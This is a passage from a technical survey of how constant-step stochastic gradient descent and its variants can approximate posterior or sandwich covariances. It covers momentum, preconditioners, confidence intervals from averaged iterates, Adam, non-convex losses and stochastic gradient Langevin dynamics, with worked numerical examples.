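Only the full matrix came close to the posterior on all three datasets. On the skin data, the diagonal matrix did worse than the single step size. Under the four assumptions, an optimal diagonal matrix could not do worse, because a single step size is a special case of a diagonal matrix. A gap in the proof of the diagonal formula may explain this result. The proof treats the determinant of ΣH⁻¹ as independent of H, which is true only in special cases, such as when J and C are both diagonal. The result for the full matrix doesn't need this step, because substituting H* into the covariance equation gives J⁻¹/N directly.

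Mandt and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch on the wine data to a different cause. This data set is the smallest and has a wide posterior, so it needs large steps, and the third assumption begins to fail.

### Momentum

Most networks train with momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous one:

vₜ₊₁ = β vₜ − η ĝ(θₜ), θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁.

The coefficient β is often about 0.9. Mandt and colleagues find that in continuous time momentum changes only the size of the covariance:

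ΣJ + JΣ = η / ((1 − β)B) · C.

With momentum β and step size η, the iterates spread as they would without momentum at a step size of η/(1 − β). For the running example at B = 16, β = 0.9 therefore lowers the correct step sizes to about 0.0008 for the posterior and 0.0032 for the sandwich variance. Adding this momentum after tuning the step size without it makes the variance about ten times too large.

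*A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* (Lee, Zummo and Wu, 2026) proves that this scaling is correct in the limit of small steps at a fixed β. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss but allows the gradient noise to vary with the weights.

The exact variance is also available for one weight with constant noise. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive

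V = η s² / ( a(1 − β)(2 − ηa/(1 + β)) ).

At a given value of η/(1 − β), the error of the small-step rule is much smaller with momentum than without it. In the B = 500 example, the small-step rule with β = 0.9 gives η = 0.1. The resulting variance is 0.0041, less than 3% above the target, whereas without momentum it was twice the target. The drawback is a longer initial phase, because the influence of the starting point shrinks by about 5% per step, compared with two thirds per step for plain SGD at η = 0.667.

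### Correcting for large steps and changing noise

Repeating the one-weight calculation with matrices removes the continuous-time approximation. Liu and colleagues obtain

ΣJ + JΣ − ηJΣJ = (η/B) C.

The extra term ηJΣJ is the difference from the continuous-time equation. According to *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), it is negligible when η times the largest curvature is small.

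Liu and colleagues checked the formula by simulating 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, with one weight of curvature 1 and constant noise. The discrete formula matched the variance at every stable step size. The continuous-time formula was acceptable only below a step size of about 1, and it did not predict the divergence at 2. In two dimensions, it also got the shape of the distribution wrong. With curvatures of 1 and 0.1, the true variance exceeded the continuous-time value mostly in the steep direction, where ηλ is larger.

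This equation still assumes that the noise is the same at every value of the weight. That is true when estimating a mean, because every observation's loss has the same curvature. In a regression of y on x, the curvature of an observation's loss increases with the size of x, so the gradients change by different amounts as the weight moves away from the minimum, and the minibatch gradient becomes noisier.

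Wang and colleagues include this effect by approximating each observation's loss separately:

ℓₙ(θ) ≈ ℓₙ(θ̂) + ∇ℓₙ(θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Jₙ (θ − θ̂),

where Jₙ is the curvature matrix of observation n. SGD on these quadratic losses has an update that is linear in θ, so its covariance has an exact equation. With a negligible prior and minibatches drawn with replacement, the gradient noise, averaged over the stationary distribution, has covariance

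K = (1/B) ( C + (1/N) Σₙ JₙΣJₙ − JΣJ ),

in which Σₙ denotes a sum over observations and the plain Σ is the covariance of the weights. Sampling without replacement multiplies K by (N − B)/(N − 1). The covariance of the weights then satisfies

HJΣ + ΣJH = H(K + JΣJ)H.

One can solve this pair of equations for Σ to predict the spread under a given preconditioner, or for H to find the preconditioner that produces a desired spread.

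For one weight the solution is

V = η(c/B) / (2a − η(a² + v/B)),

where v is the variance of the curvature between observations. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent formula that also covers momentum. Suppose the running example were a regression through the origin, with a standard normal input and outcome noise of variance 4. It would have the same a and c, but v would be 2. At B = 16 and η = 0.0315 the variance would rise only from 0.00400 to 0.00401. The effect is larger with many weights, because movement in every weight adds to the noise in every other, and also when a few observations have very large curvatures.

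For losses that are not quadratic, the result is an approximation. Wang and colleagues bound its error, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the true stationary distribution and that of the quadratic approximation. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired draws from the two distributions, over all ways of pairing them, and it is at most a constant times η/B. The spread is of order √η, so the relative error of the covariance is at most a constant times √η.

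The bound requires each observation's loss to be convex, with bounded second and third derivatives, and the average loss to be strongly convex. The step size must also be below both Bμ/(200L²) and 1/(4L), where μ is the smallest curvature at the minimum and L is an upper bound on the curvature. With B = 16, L = 1 and μ = 0.01, this means a step size below 0.0008. In simulations with 2,000 observations and 50 weights, the measured distance grew roughly in proportion to η/B, as the theorem predicts, and stayed well below the bound. For SGD with momentum, the explicit bound of this form covers only momentum coefficients proportional to the step size, which excludes the usual 0.9.

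Their tuning procedure aims for the sandwich covariance and has five steps.

1. Draw a random subset of M observations and find the weights θ̂ that minimise the loss on it.
2. On the same subset, estimate J as the average of the second derivatives at θ̂, and C as the average of ∇ℓₙ(θ̂)∇ℓₙ(θ̂)ᵀ.
3. Compute the target covariance J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/N.
4. Put the target in place of Σ in the two equations above and solve them numerically for the preconditioner H.
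5. Start SGD at θ̂, run it with H in place of the step size, and keep the iterates.

The error bound is for a single step size, so it does not apply directly to the matrix H from step 4. If H is symmetric positive definite, a change of coordinates can turn it into a single step size, but this also changes the curvatures and therefore the constants in the bound.

### How much the correction helps

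Wang and colleagues compared several tuning rules within this procedure, changing only how step 4 computes H. They measured error as the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the difference between the covariance of the iterates and the sandwich covariance, divided by the Frobenius norm of the sandwich covariance. An error of 0 means the two covariances match, and iterates that never moved would have an error of 1.

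In the first experiment, they simulated 5,000 observations for a linear regression with 50 weights. The true noise variance rose with the size of the inputs, although the fitted model assumed it was constant, and 1% of the observations were outliers with shifted and noisier outcomes. They used both the ordinary log loss and a robust loss, the β-divergence, which gives less weight to improbable observations. They also fitted linear regressions to the Boston housing data. They fitted Poisson regressions to 5,000 simulated counts, using 50 weights and a correct model, and to German credit data with 20 variables on 1,000 loan applicants.

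| Data and loss | Continuous-time rule, B = 16 | Corrected rule, B = 16 | Continuous-time rule, B = 10% of N | Corrected rule, B = 10% of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear, log loss | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.975 | 0.672 |
| Simulated linear, robust loss | 0.640 | 0.695 | 1.006 | 0.748 |
| Boston housing, log loss | 0.247 | 0.337 | 0.589 | 0.352 |
| Boston housing, robust loss | 2.054 | 2.782 | 3.126 | 1.398 |
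| Simulated Poisson | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.230 | 0.211 |
| German credit, Poisson | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.154 |

With minibatches of 16, the older continuous-time rule had the lower average error in five of the six rows, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all six, so neither rule is clearly better. With minibatches of 10% of the data, the corrected rule had the lower average error in every row. The intervals overlap in both Poisson rows but not in the four linear regression rows. The narrowest gap is on Boston housing with the log loss, where the intervals are 0.443 to 0.804 for the older rule and 0.274 to 0.441 for the corrected one.

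The corrected rule's errors are still large in several rows. On the simulated linear data, the error is 0.672. The step-size calculation is nearly exact for a linear regression, so most of this error must come from elsewhere, perhaps from estimating J and C on a subset. On Boston housing at the larger batch size, SGD with the corrected rule has an error of 0.352 relative to the sandwich covariance, about the same as the ordinary posterior's 0.358.

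Better covariance also did not clearly improve calibration. For the simulated linear data with the log loss, Wang and colleagues measured how far the quantile levels were from the uniform distribution that correct uncertainty would produce. At the larger batch size, the error was 0.179 for the older rule and 0.174 for the corrected one, a difference well within the experiment's uncertainty. The posterior's error was 0.418. Aiming for the sandwich covariance instead of the posterior therefore mattered far more here than the choice between the two rules.

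They also tested two earlier discrete-time rules, which did much worse. One assumes a correctly specified linear regression, and its covariance error on Boston housing with the log loss was at least ten million at both batch sizes. The other assumes constant noise with C proportional to J, and its error was 0.991 on the simulated Poisson data at the larger batch size. This result is puzzling because the Poisson model was correct, so C and J should have been nearly equal. The published algorithm sets the noise covariance for this rule to J instead of J/B, which would make the steps far too small and may explain the failure. The same table lists a calibration error of 1.376 for this rule, although such a distance cannot exceed 1. These numbers are weak evidence against a constant-noise rule with the right scaling.

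The correction has a clearer advantage when the step size is given and the task is to predict the spread. For the simulated Poisson regression at a step size of 0.1, the Frobenius error of the predicted covariance (here not divided by the norm of the target) was 0.237 for the continuous-time equation and 0.030 for the corrected one. At 0.5, the errors were 0.545 and 0.202. On the credit data, the corrected errors were also smaller, by a factor of three to nine. Tuning with small minibatches seldom requires steps this large, so the two rules performed similarly at B = 16.

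Wang and colleagues ran a test of this second kind on a neural network with tanh activations and two hidden layers of two and three neurons. The network predicted disease progression from the Diabetes data set, a standard small regression problem. They compared the predicted covariance with that of the late iterates for step sizes from about 0.001 to 0.1, repeating the experiment 30 times. At small step sizes, all the equations were about equally accurate. As the step size grew, the continuous-time prediction became inaccurate, while the corrected one stayed close. The experiment supports the formula for the spread of SGD in a non-convex model with a few dozen weights, but it did not test whether a network tuned to the sandwich covariance gives reliable intervals or predictions.

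The matrices require a lot of memory and computation for larger networks. J, C and H each have D² entries, so with a million weights, each matrix takes four terabytes at four bytes per entry. Estimating J and C takes time proportional to MD², and inverting J takes time proportional to D³. Wang and colleagues suggest diagonal or low-rank approximations as future work. A diagonal H needs little memory and computation, but it can perform much worse than a full matrix, as the wine and protein results above show.

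The other obstacle is that the error bounds require strong convexity, though the covariance equations don't. Networks often have directions in which the loss is almost flat. In those directions, J⁻¹ is very large and hard to estimate, and the autocorrelation time of plain SGD, 2/(ηλ) − 1 for curvature λ, becomes very long. With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 10⁻⁶, one independent sample in that direction would take 200 million steps.

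## Building confidence intervals from averaged iterates

The covariance of plain SGD's iterates usually has the wrong shape, and correcting it fully takes a preconditioner with D² entries. The average of many iterates needs no such correction, because in a long enough run its covariance has the sandwich form at any small step size. A confidence interval around the average still requires an estimate of its variance.

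### Why the step size cancels

For one weight with curvature a, the SGD update rearranges to

θₜ − θ̂ = −εₜ/a − (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)/(ηa),

where εₜ is the gradient noise. In an average over T steps, the differences between neighbouring iterates cancel except at the two ends of the run:

θ̄ − θ̂ = −(1/(aT)) Σₜ εₜ − (θ_T − θ₀)/(ηaT).

The noise term has variance c/(Ba²T), which does not depend on the step size. Larger steps spread the iterates more widely but also shorten the autocorrelation time, and the two effects cancel. The end term depends on the step size, but it shrinks as 1/T, while the noise term shrinks only as 1/√T.

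One pass through the data has BT = N, so the variance of the average should be about c/(a²N), which is 0.004 in the running example and equals the sandwich variance. This approximation holds only if the pass is much longer than the autocorrelation time. With B = 16, a pass is 62.5 steps. At η = 0.5, the autocorrelation time is 3 steps and the exact variance of the average is 0.0039. At η = 0.0315, the autocorrelation time is a full pass and the variance is only 0.0023. At η = 0.008, the variance is 0.0009, slightly less than that of a single iterate.

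These figures assume that each step draws its minibatch independently. Most training code instead shuffles the data and uses every observation once per pass. In the running example, the noise terms of a shuffled pass sum to exactly zero, leaving only the end term. At η = 0.5 the variance of the average is about 0.0002, so the average's fluctuations from pass to pass greatly understate the uncertainty.

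### The Polyak–Ruppert theorem

Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, proved the general result. Suppose every step uses fresh observations, the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and the step size decreases as η₀t^(−γ) with γ between ½ and 1. Then, as T grows,

√T (θ̄ − θ*) → N(0, J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/B).

A run of T steps uses N = BT observations, so the average has covariance J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/N. In large samples, a single pass of SGD therefore estimates θ* as accurately as an exact fit to the same data. The constants η₀ and γ do not affect the limiting distribution. The step size has to decrease because a constant one generally leaves the average biased unless the loss is quadratic.

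The approximation improves slowly. In *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2026) constructed a one-weight loss with curvature between ½ and 3/2 and studied the worst coverage error over all one-sided intervals. This error shrinks at the rate T^(1/2−γ) + T^(γ−1), where T is the number of steps. Part of it arises because changing curvature near the minimum pushes the average to one side. The rest comes from the gap between the variance after T steps and its limit. The best choice, γ = ¾, gives a rate of T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps.

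That calculation treats the limiting variance as known. Belomestny and colleagues proved that, for estimators that use only the iterates and step sizes, the worst-case relative error of the estimated variance over a family of quadratic losses can fall no faster than T^(−(1−γ)/2). At γ = ¾, halving this error takes at least 256 times as many steps. Keeping both errors small takes the fewest steps at γ = ⅔, where halving them requires at least 64 times as many. An interval can have good coverage without an accurate variance estimate, and several of the methods below rely on this.

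Repeated passes over a fixed data set reduce only the numerical error, which is the difference between the average and the fitted weight θ̂. In the running example, this error has variance of about 0.004/m after m passes with independently drawn minibatches, while the difference between θ̂ and θ* still has variance 0.004. An interval based only on the numerical error after 100 passes would be about ten times too narrow for θ*.

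### Using averages as samples

Mandt and colleagues turned the one-pass average into a sampler. Once the run has reached its stationary distribution, their algorithm averages the iterates over N/B steps, stores the average as one sample and starts a new window. The windows don't overlap, because overlap would make the samples strongly correlated. If the model is correct, C equals J and the samples have covariance of about J⁻¹/N, which matches the posterior covariance without a preconditioner.

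In a direction with curvature λ, a window of one pass multiplies the desired variance by approximately

1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x, with x = ηλN/B.

The shortfall stays below 10% only if x is at least about 10 in the flattest direction, and stability in the steepest direction requires η < 2/λ_max. With N = 1,000 and B = 16, both conditions can hold only if the steepest curvature is less than about 12 times the flattest. Neural networks usually have a far wider range of curvatures.

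Mandt and colleagues also argued that a sampler of this kind needs at least about N gradient evaluations for each independent posterior sample. If it needed fewer, the mean of many samples would estimate θ̂ more accurately than averaged SGD does with the same number of gradient evaluations. That would contradict the optimality of averaged SGD among methods that use only noisy gradients. The argument assumes a correct model and a large data set, and it does not cover methods that use extra information about the noise, such as stored full gradients.

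Negrea and colleagues call the claim that each pass gives one posterior sample erroneous. When η/B shrinks as 1/N, as in their large-sample limit, x stays constant, so the shortfall persists in large data sets. In the running example, x is about 2 at the step size that gives the iterates the sandwich variance. A one-pass average then has 57% of the sandwich variance, whether N is a thousand or a billion. Averaging over m passes multiplies x by m, so an eight-pass average has 94% of its nominal variance of 0.004/8.

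Their experiments agree with this. In a Gaussian simulation, averages over eight passes closely matched the rescaled sandwich covariance, but averages over one pass did not. One pass was also too short in a logistic regression on a million airline records. The claim can still hold when larger steps are possible, as in the running example at η = 0.5. When larger steps are not possible, a longer window gives the right shape, and multiplying the deviations from the centre by √m restores the scale.

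### Intervals without the curvature matrix

In the classical setting of a single pass over fresh data, a 95% interval for one weight is

θ̄ ± 1.96 √(σ²/T),

where σ² is the limiting variance of √T(θ̄ − θ*). The direct way to find σ² is to estimate J and C and form the sandwich, which is too expensive for a large network. Several methods use only the iterates instead.

**Batch means** divides the run into consecutive stretches and averages the iterates within each. If the stretches are long, their averages are nearly independent, and the variance between them, multiplied by the length of a stretch, estimates σ². With decreasing step sizes the autocorrelation time grows, so the stretches must grow too. The method needs only running sums, but the user has to choose the number of stretches. Reviewing the field in *Cheap Bootstrap for Fast Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Gradient Descent*,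 Lam and Wang (2026) describe batch means as more sensitive than competing methods to how well SGD has converged. For a Newton-type optimiser, which scales its steps by an estimate of the inverse curvature, *Inference of Online Newton Methods with Nesterov's Accelerated Sketching* (2026) uses a weighted covariance of the individual iterates instead of batches.

**Random scaling** doesn't try to estimate σ² accurately. It adds up the deviations from the average along the run and measures how far the running total strays from zero:

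V̂ = (1/T²) Σₛ ( Σᵢ≤ₛ (θᵢ − θ̄) )², summed over s = 1, …, T.

Both V̂ and the squared error of the average are proportional to σ², so σ² cancels from their ratio. The ratio has a known distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the 95% interval is θ̄ ± 6.75 √(V̂/T). This method doesn't require choosing a batch size, but intervals for arbitrary combinations of weights require updating a D × D matrix at every step. *High Confidence Level Inference is Almost Free using Parallel Stochastic Optimization* (Zhu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in earlier comparisons, this method had better coverage than batch means and similar coverage to the direct sandwich estimate.

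**The online bootstrap** runs many perturbed copies of SGD alongside the original. All copies use the same observations, but each multiplies every gradient by its own random factor with mean 1 and variance 1. The spread of the copies' averages then approximates how much the original's average would vary across repeated data sets. The usual version needs enough copies to estimate this spread well. Its developers used 200 for linear regressions with 10 or 20 weights, which makes training take about 200 times as much computation.

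Lam and Wang reduce the number of copies to a handful. With R copies whose averages are θ̄₁, …, θ̄_R, their **cheap bootstrap** computes

s² = (1/R) Σᵣ (θ̄ᵣ − θ̄)²

and uses the interval θ̄ ± t_R s, where t_R is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t-distribution with R degrees of freedom. In large samples, the error θ̄ − θ* and the differences θ̄ᵣ − θ̄ behave like independent draws from the same Gaussian. Their ratio therefore has exactly this t-distribution, even for R = 1. An offline version resamples the data with replacement and reruns SGD instead of perturbing the gradients.

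In regression experiments, Lam and Wang's method generally had the most accurate coverage of those they compared, and three copies were enough, though the intervals were wider. The proof requires the loss on each observation to be strongly convex. Linear regression with two weights violates this condition, because the loss on one observation has no curvature in some direction. Lam and Wang suggest that conditions on the average curvature might suffice, but do not prove it.

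**Parallel runs** give an interval without perturbation. Zhu and colleagues divide the data among K separate runs (they recommend about six), average the iterates within each, and treat the K averages as independent estimates. The interval is the mean of these estimates ± t_{K−1} times their standard deviation divided by √K. The total number of gradient evaluations is the same as for a single run, but each run sees only 1/K of the data and may still be far from the large-sample limit.

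Using fewer runs or copies widens the interval, as the table shows for the running example. If the variance were known, the interval would extend 0.124 to each side.

| Cheap bootstrap copies | Parallel runs | t quantile | Average half-width of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.71 | 0.641 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.30 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.18 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.57 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.23 | 0.137 |

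Zhu and colleagues compared six parallel runs against random scaling in 10,000 repetitions of linear and logistic regressions. They measured the error in the miss rate as a fraction of the intended rate, which is a strict measure for 99% or 99.9% intervals. This error generally fell faster for parallel runs, which also took less computing time and gave slightly wider intervals. In logistic regression with 20 weights, both methods had large errors in small samples, and parallel runs were worse at first because they split the data. In linear regression, parallel runs had better coverage than an interval based on the true limiting covariance. This is probably because the variance in a finite run differs from its limit, and the variation between runs reflects the actual variance.

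### Dependent data and adaptive optimisers

Suppose the observations in the running example were hourly temperatures, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring hours that halves with each additional hour of separation. The variance of their mean would then be 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 3 times as large, 0.012 instead of 0.004. An online bootstrap with independent factors does not account for this increase, so its intervals are too narrow by a factor of 1.7. Parallel runs can also fail if they receive observations in rotation, because neighbouring hours then go to different runs and the runs' errors become correlated. Giving each run a contiguous period largely solves this problem.

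A block bootstrap keeps neighbouring observations together. Belomestny and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Samsonov and co-authors that gives a guarantee for such intervals when the data come from a Markov chain and the update is linear in the weights. They also cite a 2026 finding by Cai and co-authors that dependence can shift the centre of the average, even for a linear update.

Adam, a standard adaptive optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. An and Huo (2026) proved in *A Polyak–Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum* that this rescaling does not change the covariance of the averaged weights, which remains the ordinary sandwich. Their proof is for a version of Adam that lengthens the memory of both running averages as training proceeds, whereas the usual version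 fixes it with coefficients such as 0.9 and 0.999. The theorem also covers an L2 penalty added to the loss, in which case the covariance is the sandwich for the penalised loss, but not the weight decay in AdamW, which bypasses the rescaling.

*Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) covers fixed coefficients with a decreasing step size. If Adam converges, the average is again asymptotically normal, but it is centered on a point where Adam's expected update is zero, which need not be a minimum of the loss. These points can differ because Adam shrinks rare large gradients more than frequent small ones. In an extreme case with no memory, the update depends almost entirely on the sign of the gradient, so Adam with minibatches of one observation would estimate the median of the data instead of the mean. The covariance also depends on Adam's dynamics and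 is not generally the sandwich covariance.

Convergence is doubtful in deep networks. Dereich and Jentzen report that in earlier simulations, averages over the whole history of Adam improved on the final iterate only for strongly convex problems. In deep networks the weights seem to keep drifting outwards, so including old iterates makes the average lag behind. Averages over recent iterates, such as the last 1,000, often did better. These averages are useful for optimisation, but the theorem gives no confidence interval for them while the weights are drifting.

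### Non-convex losses

Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, replaced convexity with a condition on the loss far from the origin. For positive constants α and β,

θ · ∇L(θ) ≥ α‖θ‖² − β,

so distant weights feel a pull inwards, while the loss can have any number of minima closer in. They also require the gradient to grow at most linearly with the weights, the step size to be small, and the noise to have a component whose density is positive everywhere. SGD then has a unique stationary distribution π. For a quantity φ(θ) that grows at most linearly, the average over a run satisfies

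√T ( (1/T) Σₜ φ(θₜ) − E_π[φ] ) → N(0, σ²_φ).

The interval is centred on an average over the stationary distribution, which may be far from any minimum. Yu and colleagues give the example of the loss θ² + 10 sin θ, which has minima near −1.31 and 3.84. If a run spends 90% of its time close to the lower minimum and 10% close to the other, the average weight is about −0.79, where the gradient is 5.4. A longer run only narrows the interval around this point. Changing the step size moves the centre, as they observed in robust regressions with 10 weights. Their general bound on the distance from the centre to a minimum does not shrink with the step size, but it does under stronger conditions, such as when the loss has a single critical point and grows enough around it.

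The assumptions exclude much of deep learning. With squared error and ReLU units, two trainable layers are already enough to make the gradient grow faster than linearly in the weights. Minibatches from a finite data set allow only finitely many gradients at each setting of the weights, so the gradient noise has no density. Yu and colleagues verify the assumptions for one of their regressions with continuous random noise added to the full gradient.

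### Weights or predictions

In a network, an interval for a single weight has the further defect that it depends on the order of the hidden units. Suppose the weights (1, 3) fit best in the model tanh(w₁x) + tanh(w₂x). The weights (3, 1) fit equally well, because swapping the two hidden units leaves every prediction unchanged. A run that stays near one ordering produces an interval for w₁ near 1, and another run may produce one near 3. Combining parallel runs that settle on different orderings gives a very wide interval for w₁, even if the data determine the function precisely.

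If a run visited both orderings equally often, the weights would average to (2, 2), which gives a different function. At x = 0.5 it predicts 1.52, whereas (1, 3) and (3, 1) both predict 1.37. SGD treats interchangeable units alike, so a unique stationary distribution must too, and its mean gives every such unit the same weights. The theorem's interval would then be valid for that mean, but a network with those weights would be useless.

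Averaging the predictions avoids this. Each ordering predicts 1.37, and so does their average. A predicted probability also meets the growth condition on φ automatically, because it lies between 0 and 1. Close to one minimum, the sandwich variance of a prediction ŷ(x) is

∇ŷ(x)ᵀ J⁻¹CJ⁻¹ ∇ŷ(x) / N,

with gradients taken with respect to the weights. Where the loss is flat because a change of weights leaves the function the same, ∇ŷ(x) has no component in that direction, and the uncertainty about those weights does not affect the prediction. Principal component analysis has a similar ambiguity, since many sets of basis vectors describe the same subspace. *Online Covariance Estimation for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) builds its intervals for a function of the subspace, which does not depend on the choice of basis.

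On a fixed data set, the interval around an average prediction still measures only the error from stopping the run after T steps. For the earlier day with the unusual pressure pattern, a long run could give a 50% chance of rain with an interval from 49% to 51%, even though the sampled weights give very different forecasts. Measuring how much the average forecast would change with other data requires comparing average predictions from runs on resampled data sets or on separate parts of the data.

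## Choosing a sampler that corrects or reuses the gradient noise

Tuning and averaging leave the SGD update unchanged, whereas the samplers in this section change it so that its stationary distribution is close to the posterior. The main obstacle is minibatch noise, because its size and direction depend on the data and the batch size. Some samplers add enough other noise to make the minibatch noise negligible, others damp it or cancel it over a pass through the data, and a recent one uses it as the only source of randomness. All of them are designed to reproduce the posterior variance, which is 0.001 in the running example. If the model is wrong, they do not give the sandwich variance of 0.004 without a further correction.

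### Adding noise to SGD

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, added Gaussian noise to every SGD step. Their method, SGLD for short, has the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ε/2) N ĝ(θₜ) + √ε ξₜ, with ξₜ ~ N(0, I).

From here on, ε denotes a step size instead of the gradient noise. The gradient part of the update is an ordinary SGD step with η = εN/2.

Suppose first that the gradient is exact and the steps are tiny. The update then approximates the Langevin equation,

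dθ = −(N/2) ∇L(θ) dt + dW,

and each step advances the time t by ε. For one weight with curvature a, the pull towards the minimum reduces the variance V at the rate NaV, while the noise raises it at the rate 1. The two balance at V = 1/(Na), the posterior variance. For a general loss, the pull carries probability with a flow of −(N/2)p∇L, and the noise spreads it with a flow of −½∇p. These flows cancel everywhere if p is proportional to exp(−NL), which is the posterior.

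Minibatches add a second source of noise. The noise the sampler injects at each step has variance ε, and the minibatch noise adds variance (εN/2)²c/B, where c is the per-observation gradient variance. Halving ε halves the first variance and quarters the second, so the minibatch noise becomes negligible by comparison as ε falls to zero. Welling and Teh therefore decrease ε during the run. But the chain also moves more slowly as ε falls, and in practice most users keep ε fixed.

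The variance at a fixed ε follows from the same balance as for plain SGD:

V = (1 − εNa/2)² V + ε²N²c/(4B) + ε, and hence

V = (1/(Na)) · (1 + εN²c/(4B)) / (1 − εNa/4).

The denominator accounts for the error from taking finite steps, which is usually small. The term εN²c/(4B) is the relative excess variance due to minibatch noise. In the running example with B = 16, it equals 62,500ε. At ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ the excess is 100%, so the variance is 0.002, twice the posterior's. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the excess is about 6%.

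With several weights and small steps, the covariance satisfies

½N(JΣ + ΣJ) = I + (εN²/(4B)) C.

Mandt and colleagues give the excess as εN/(2B), but their own update implies εN²/(4B). The continuous-time process they print between the update and this formula also lacks a factor of ½ in the minibatch noise. At ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, their formula gives an excess of 0.2% instead of 100%. Their conclusion that SGLD overestimates the posterior covariance still holds.

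According to the corrected equation, the covariance of SGLD is the posterior covariance plus the covariance that plain SGD would have at step size η = εN/2. For ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, η is 0.008. Plain SGD already has the posterior variance at this step size, so adding SGLD's noise doubles the variance.

Reducing ε shrinks the excess, but the computation needed per independent sample rises in proportion. The autocorrelation time is about 4/(εNa) steps, which is 4 passes through the data at ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 64 passes at 10⁻⁶. The product of the relative excess and the number of passes per independent sample is c/a, or 4 in the running example, whatever the values of ε, B and N. A larger minibatch allows larger steps, but each step processes more data, and the two effects cancel.

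Brosse and Moulines (2018) proved in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that with a step size proportional to 1/N, the common practice at the time, the stationary distribution departs from the posterior as the data set size N grows and behaves like that of SGD. In the running example, ε = 0.016/N gives twice the posterior variance at N = 1,000 and about 100 times at N = 100,000. Keeping this ratio constant requires ε to shrink as 1/N².

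For losses that are not quadratic, theorems bound the error instead. The standard proof compares SGLD with a full-gradient version that uses the same random numbers and bounds the minibatches' contribution to the error by a multiple of √ε in Wasserstein distance. This bound is loose for the running example, where the error in the standard deviation is proportional to ε. Paulin (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, derives new bounds for SGLD with a technique that had already given a bound proportional to the step size for a sampler with momentum.

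### Removing the excess variance

If the minibatch noise is known, the sampler can add that much less noise of its own. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, 2015) derives a modified SGLD that removes the minibatch bias to first order in the step size. For one weight, lowering the variance of the added noise from ε to ε(1 − εN²c/(4B)) is enough. At ε = 10⁻⁵ in the running example, minibatches then supply 62.5% of the noise and the sampler adds 37.5%. At ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ the sampler adds none, so the method is plain SGD with a tuned step size.

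Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, a method from 2012, extends this idea to many weights. It adds noise with covariance E to the gradient and multiplies the result by a preconditioner H. Mandt and colleagues show that the stationary distribution equals the posterior, under their four assumptions, if

H = (2/N) (C/B + E)⁻¹.

Without added noise, this is the preconditioner for plain SGD given earlier. Adding noise makes it possible to limit the step sizes. For the earlier pair of weights, with gradient variances of 4 and ¼, plain SGD needed step sizes of 0.008 and 0.128 to give both weights the posterior variance. Adding noise of variance 0.234 to the second weight's gradient raises its total noise to the level of the first, so a step size of 0.008 works for both. The smaller step is more stable, but it lengthens the second weight's autocorrelation time from about 15 steps to 249. Added noise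 also makes the total noise more Gaussian and helps when minibatch noise is absent in some directions. The method still depends on an estimate of C, and its usual diagonal version is only approximate.

Another approach reduces the minibatch noise itself. Brosse and Moulines analyse a version of SGLD with control variates, which estimates the gradient as

ĝ(θ) = ∇L(θ̂) + (1/B) Σ [∇ℓₙ(θ) − ∇ℓₙ(θ̂)],

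with the sum over the minibatch. The reference weights θ̂ stay fixed, and one pass at the start gives ∇L(θ̂). In the running example, the difference in brackets is θ − θ̂ for every observation, so the minibatch noise disappears completely. At ε = 4 × 10⁻⁴ the variance is then only 11% too large, and an independent sample takes 9 steps. Evaluating both gradients for 16 observations at each step comes to 288 gradients per sample, less than a third of a pass. This beats the limit of one pass per sample that Mandt and colleagues derived, because their argument excludes stored full gradients.

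Brosse and Moulines prove that this version matches the accuracy of a full-gradient sampler using computation that grows more slowly than N. This advantage depends on the chain staying close to θ̂, where the two gradients of an observation are similar, so it is lost in a network if the chain moves far from its reference weights.

Classical samplers remove the bias caused by finite steps with a Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each proposed move with a probability that keeps the posterior stationary. The test needs the loss on all the data, so the usual version doesn't work with minibatches. *JaxSGMC* (Thaler, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) provides software for several samplers, including two that apply one test to a whole series of minibatch steps. These two have no bias at a finite step size, but every test requires a pass through all the data, and they reject many moves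 in large networks.

### Momentum and friction

SGLD moves like a random walk because fresh noise changes its direction at every step. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the weights a velocity v and simulates frictionless motion over the surface N·L(θ). This motion conserves the energy N·L(θ) + ½‖v‖², and the weights can travel far in one direction before turning.

Minibatch noise disrupts this motion because each noisy gradient acts as a random push, which adds energy on average. In the running example with B = 16 and a time step of h = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the noise adds as much energy in 125 passes as the weight should have in total. Without a counterforce, the energy keeps growing and the samples spread out without limit.

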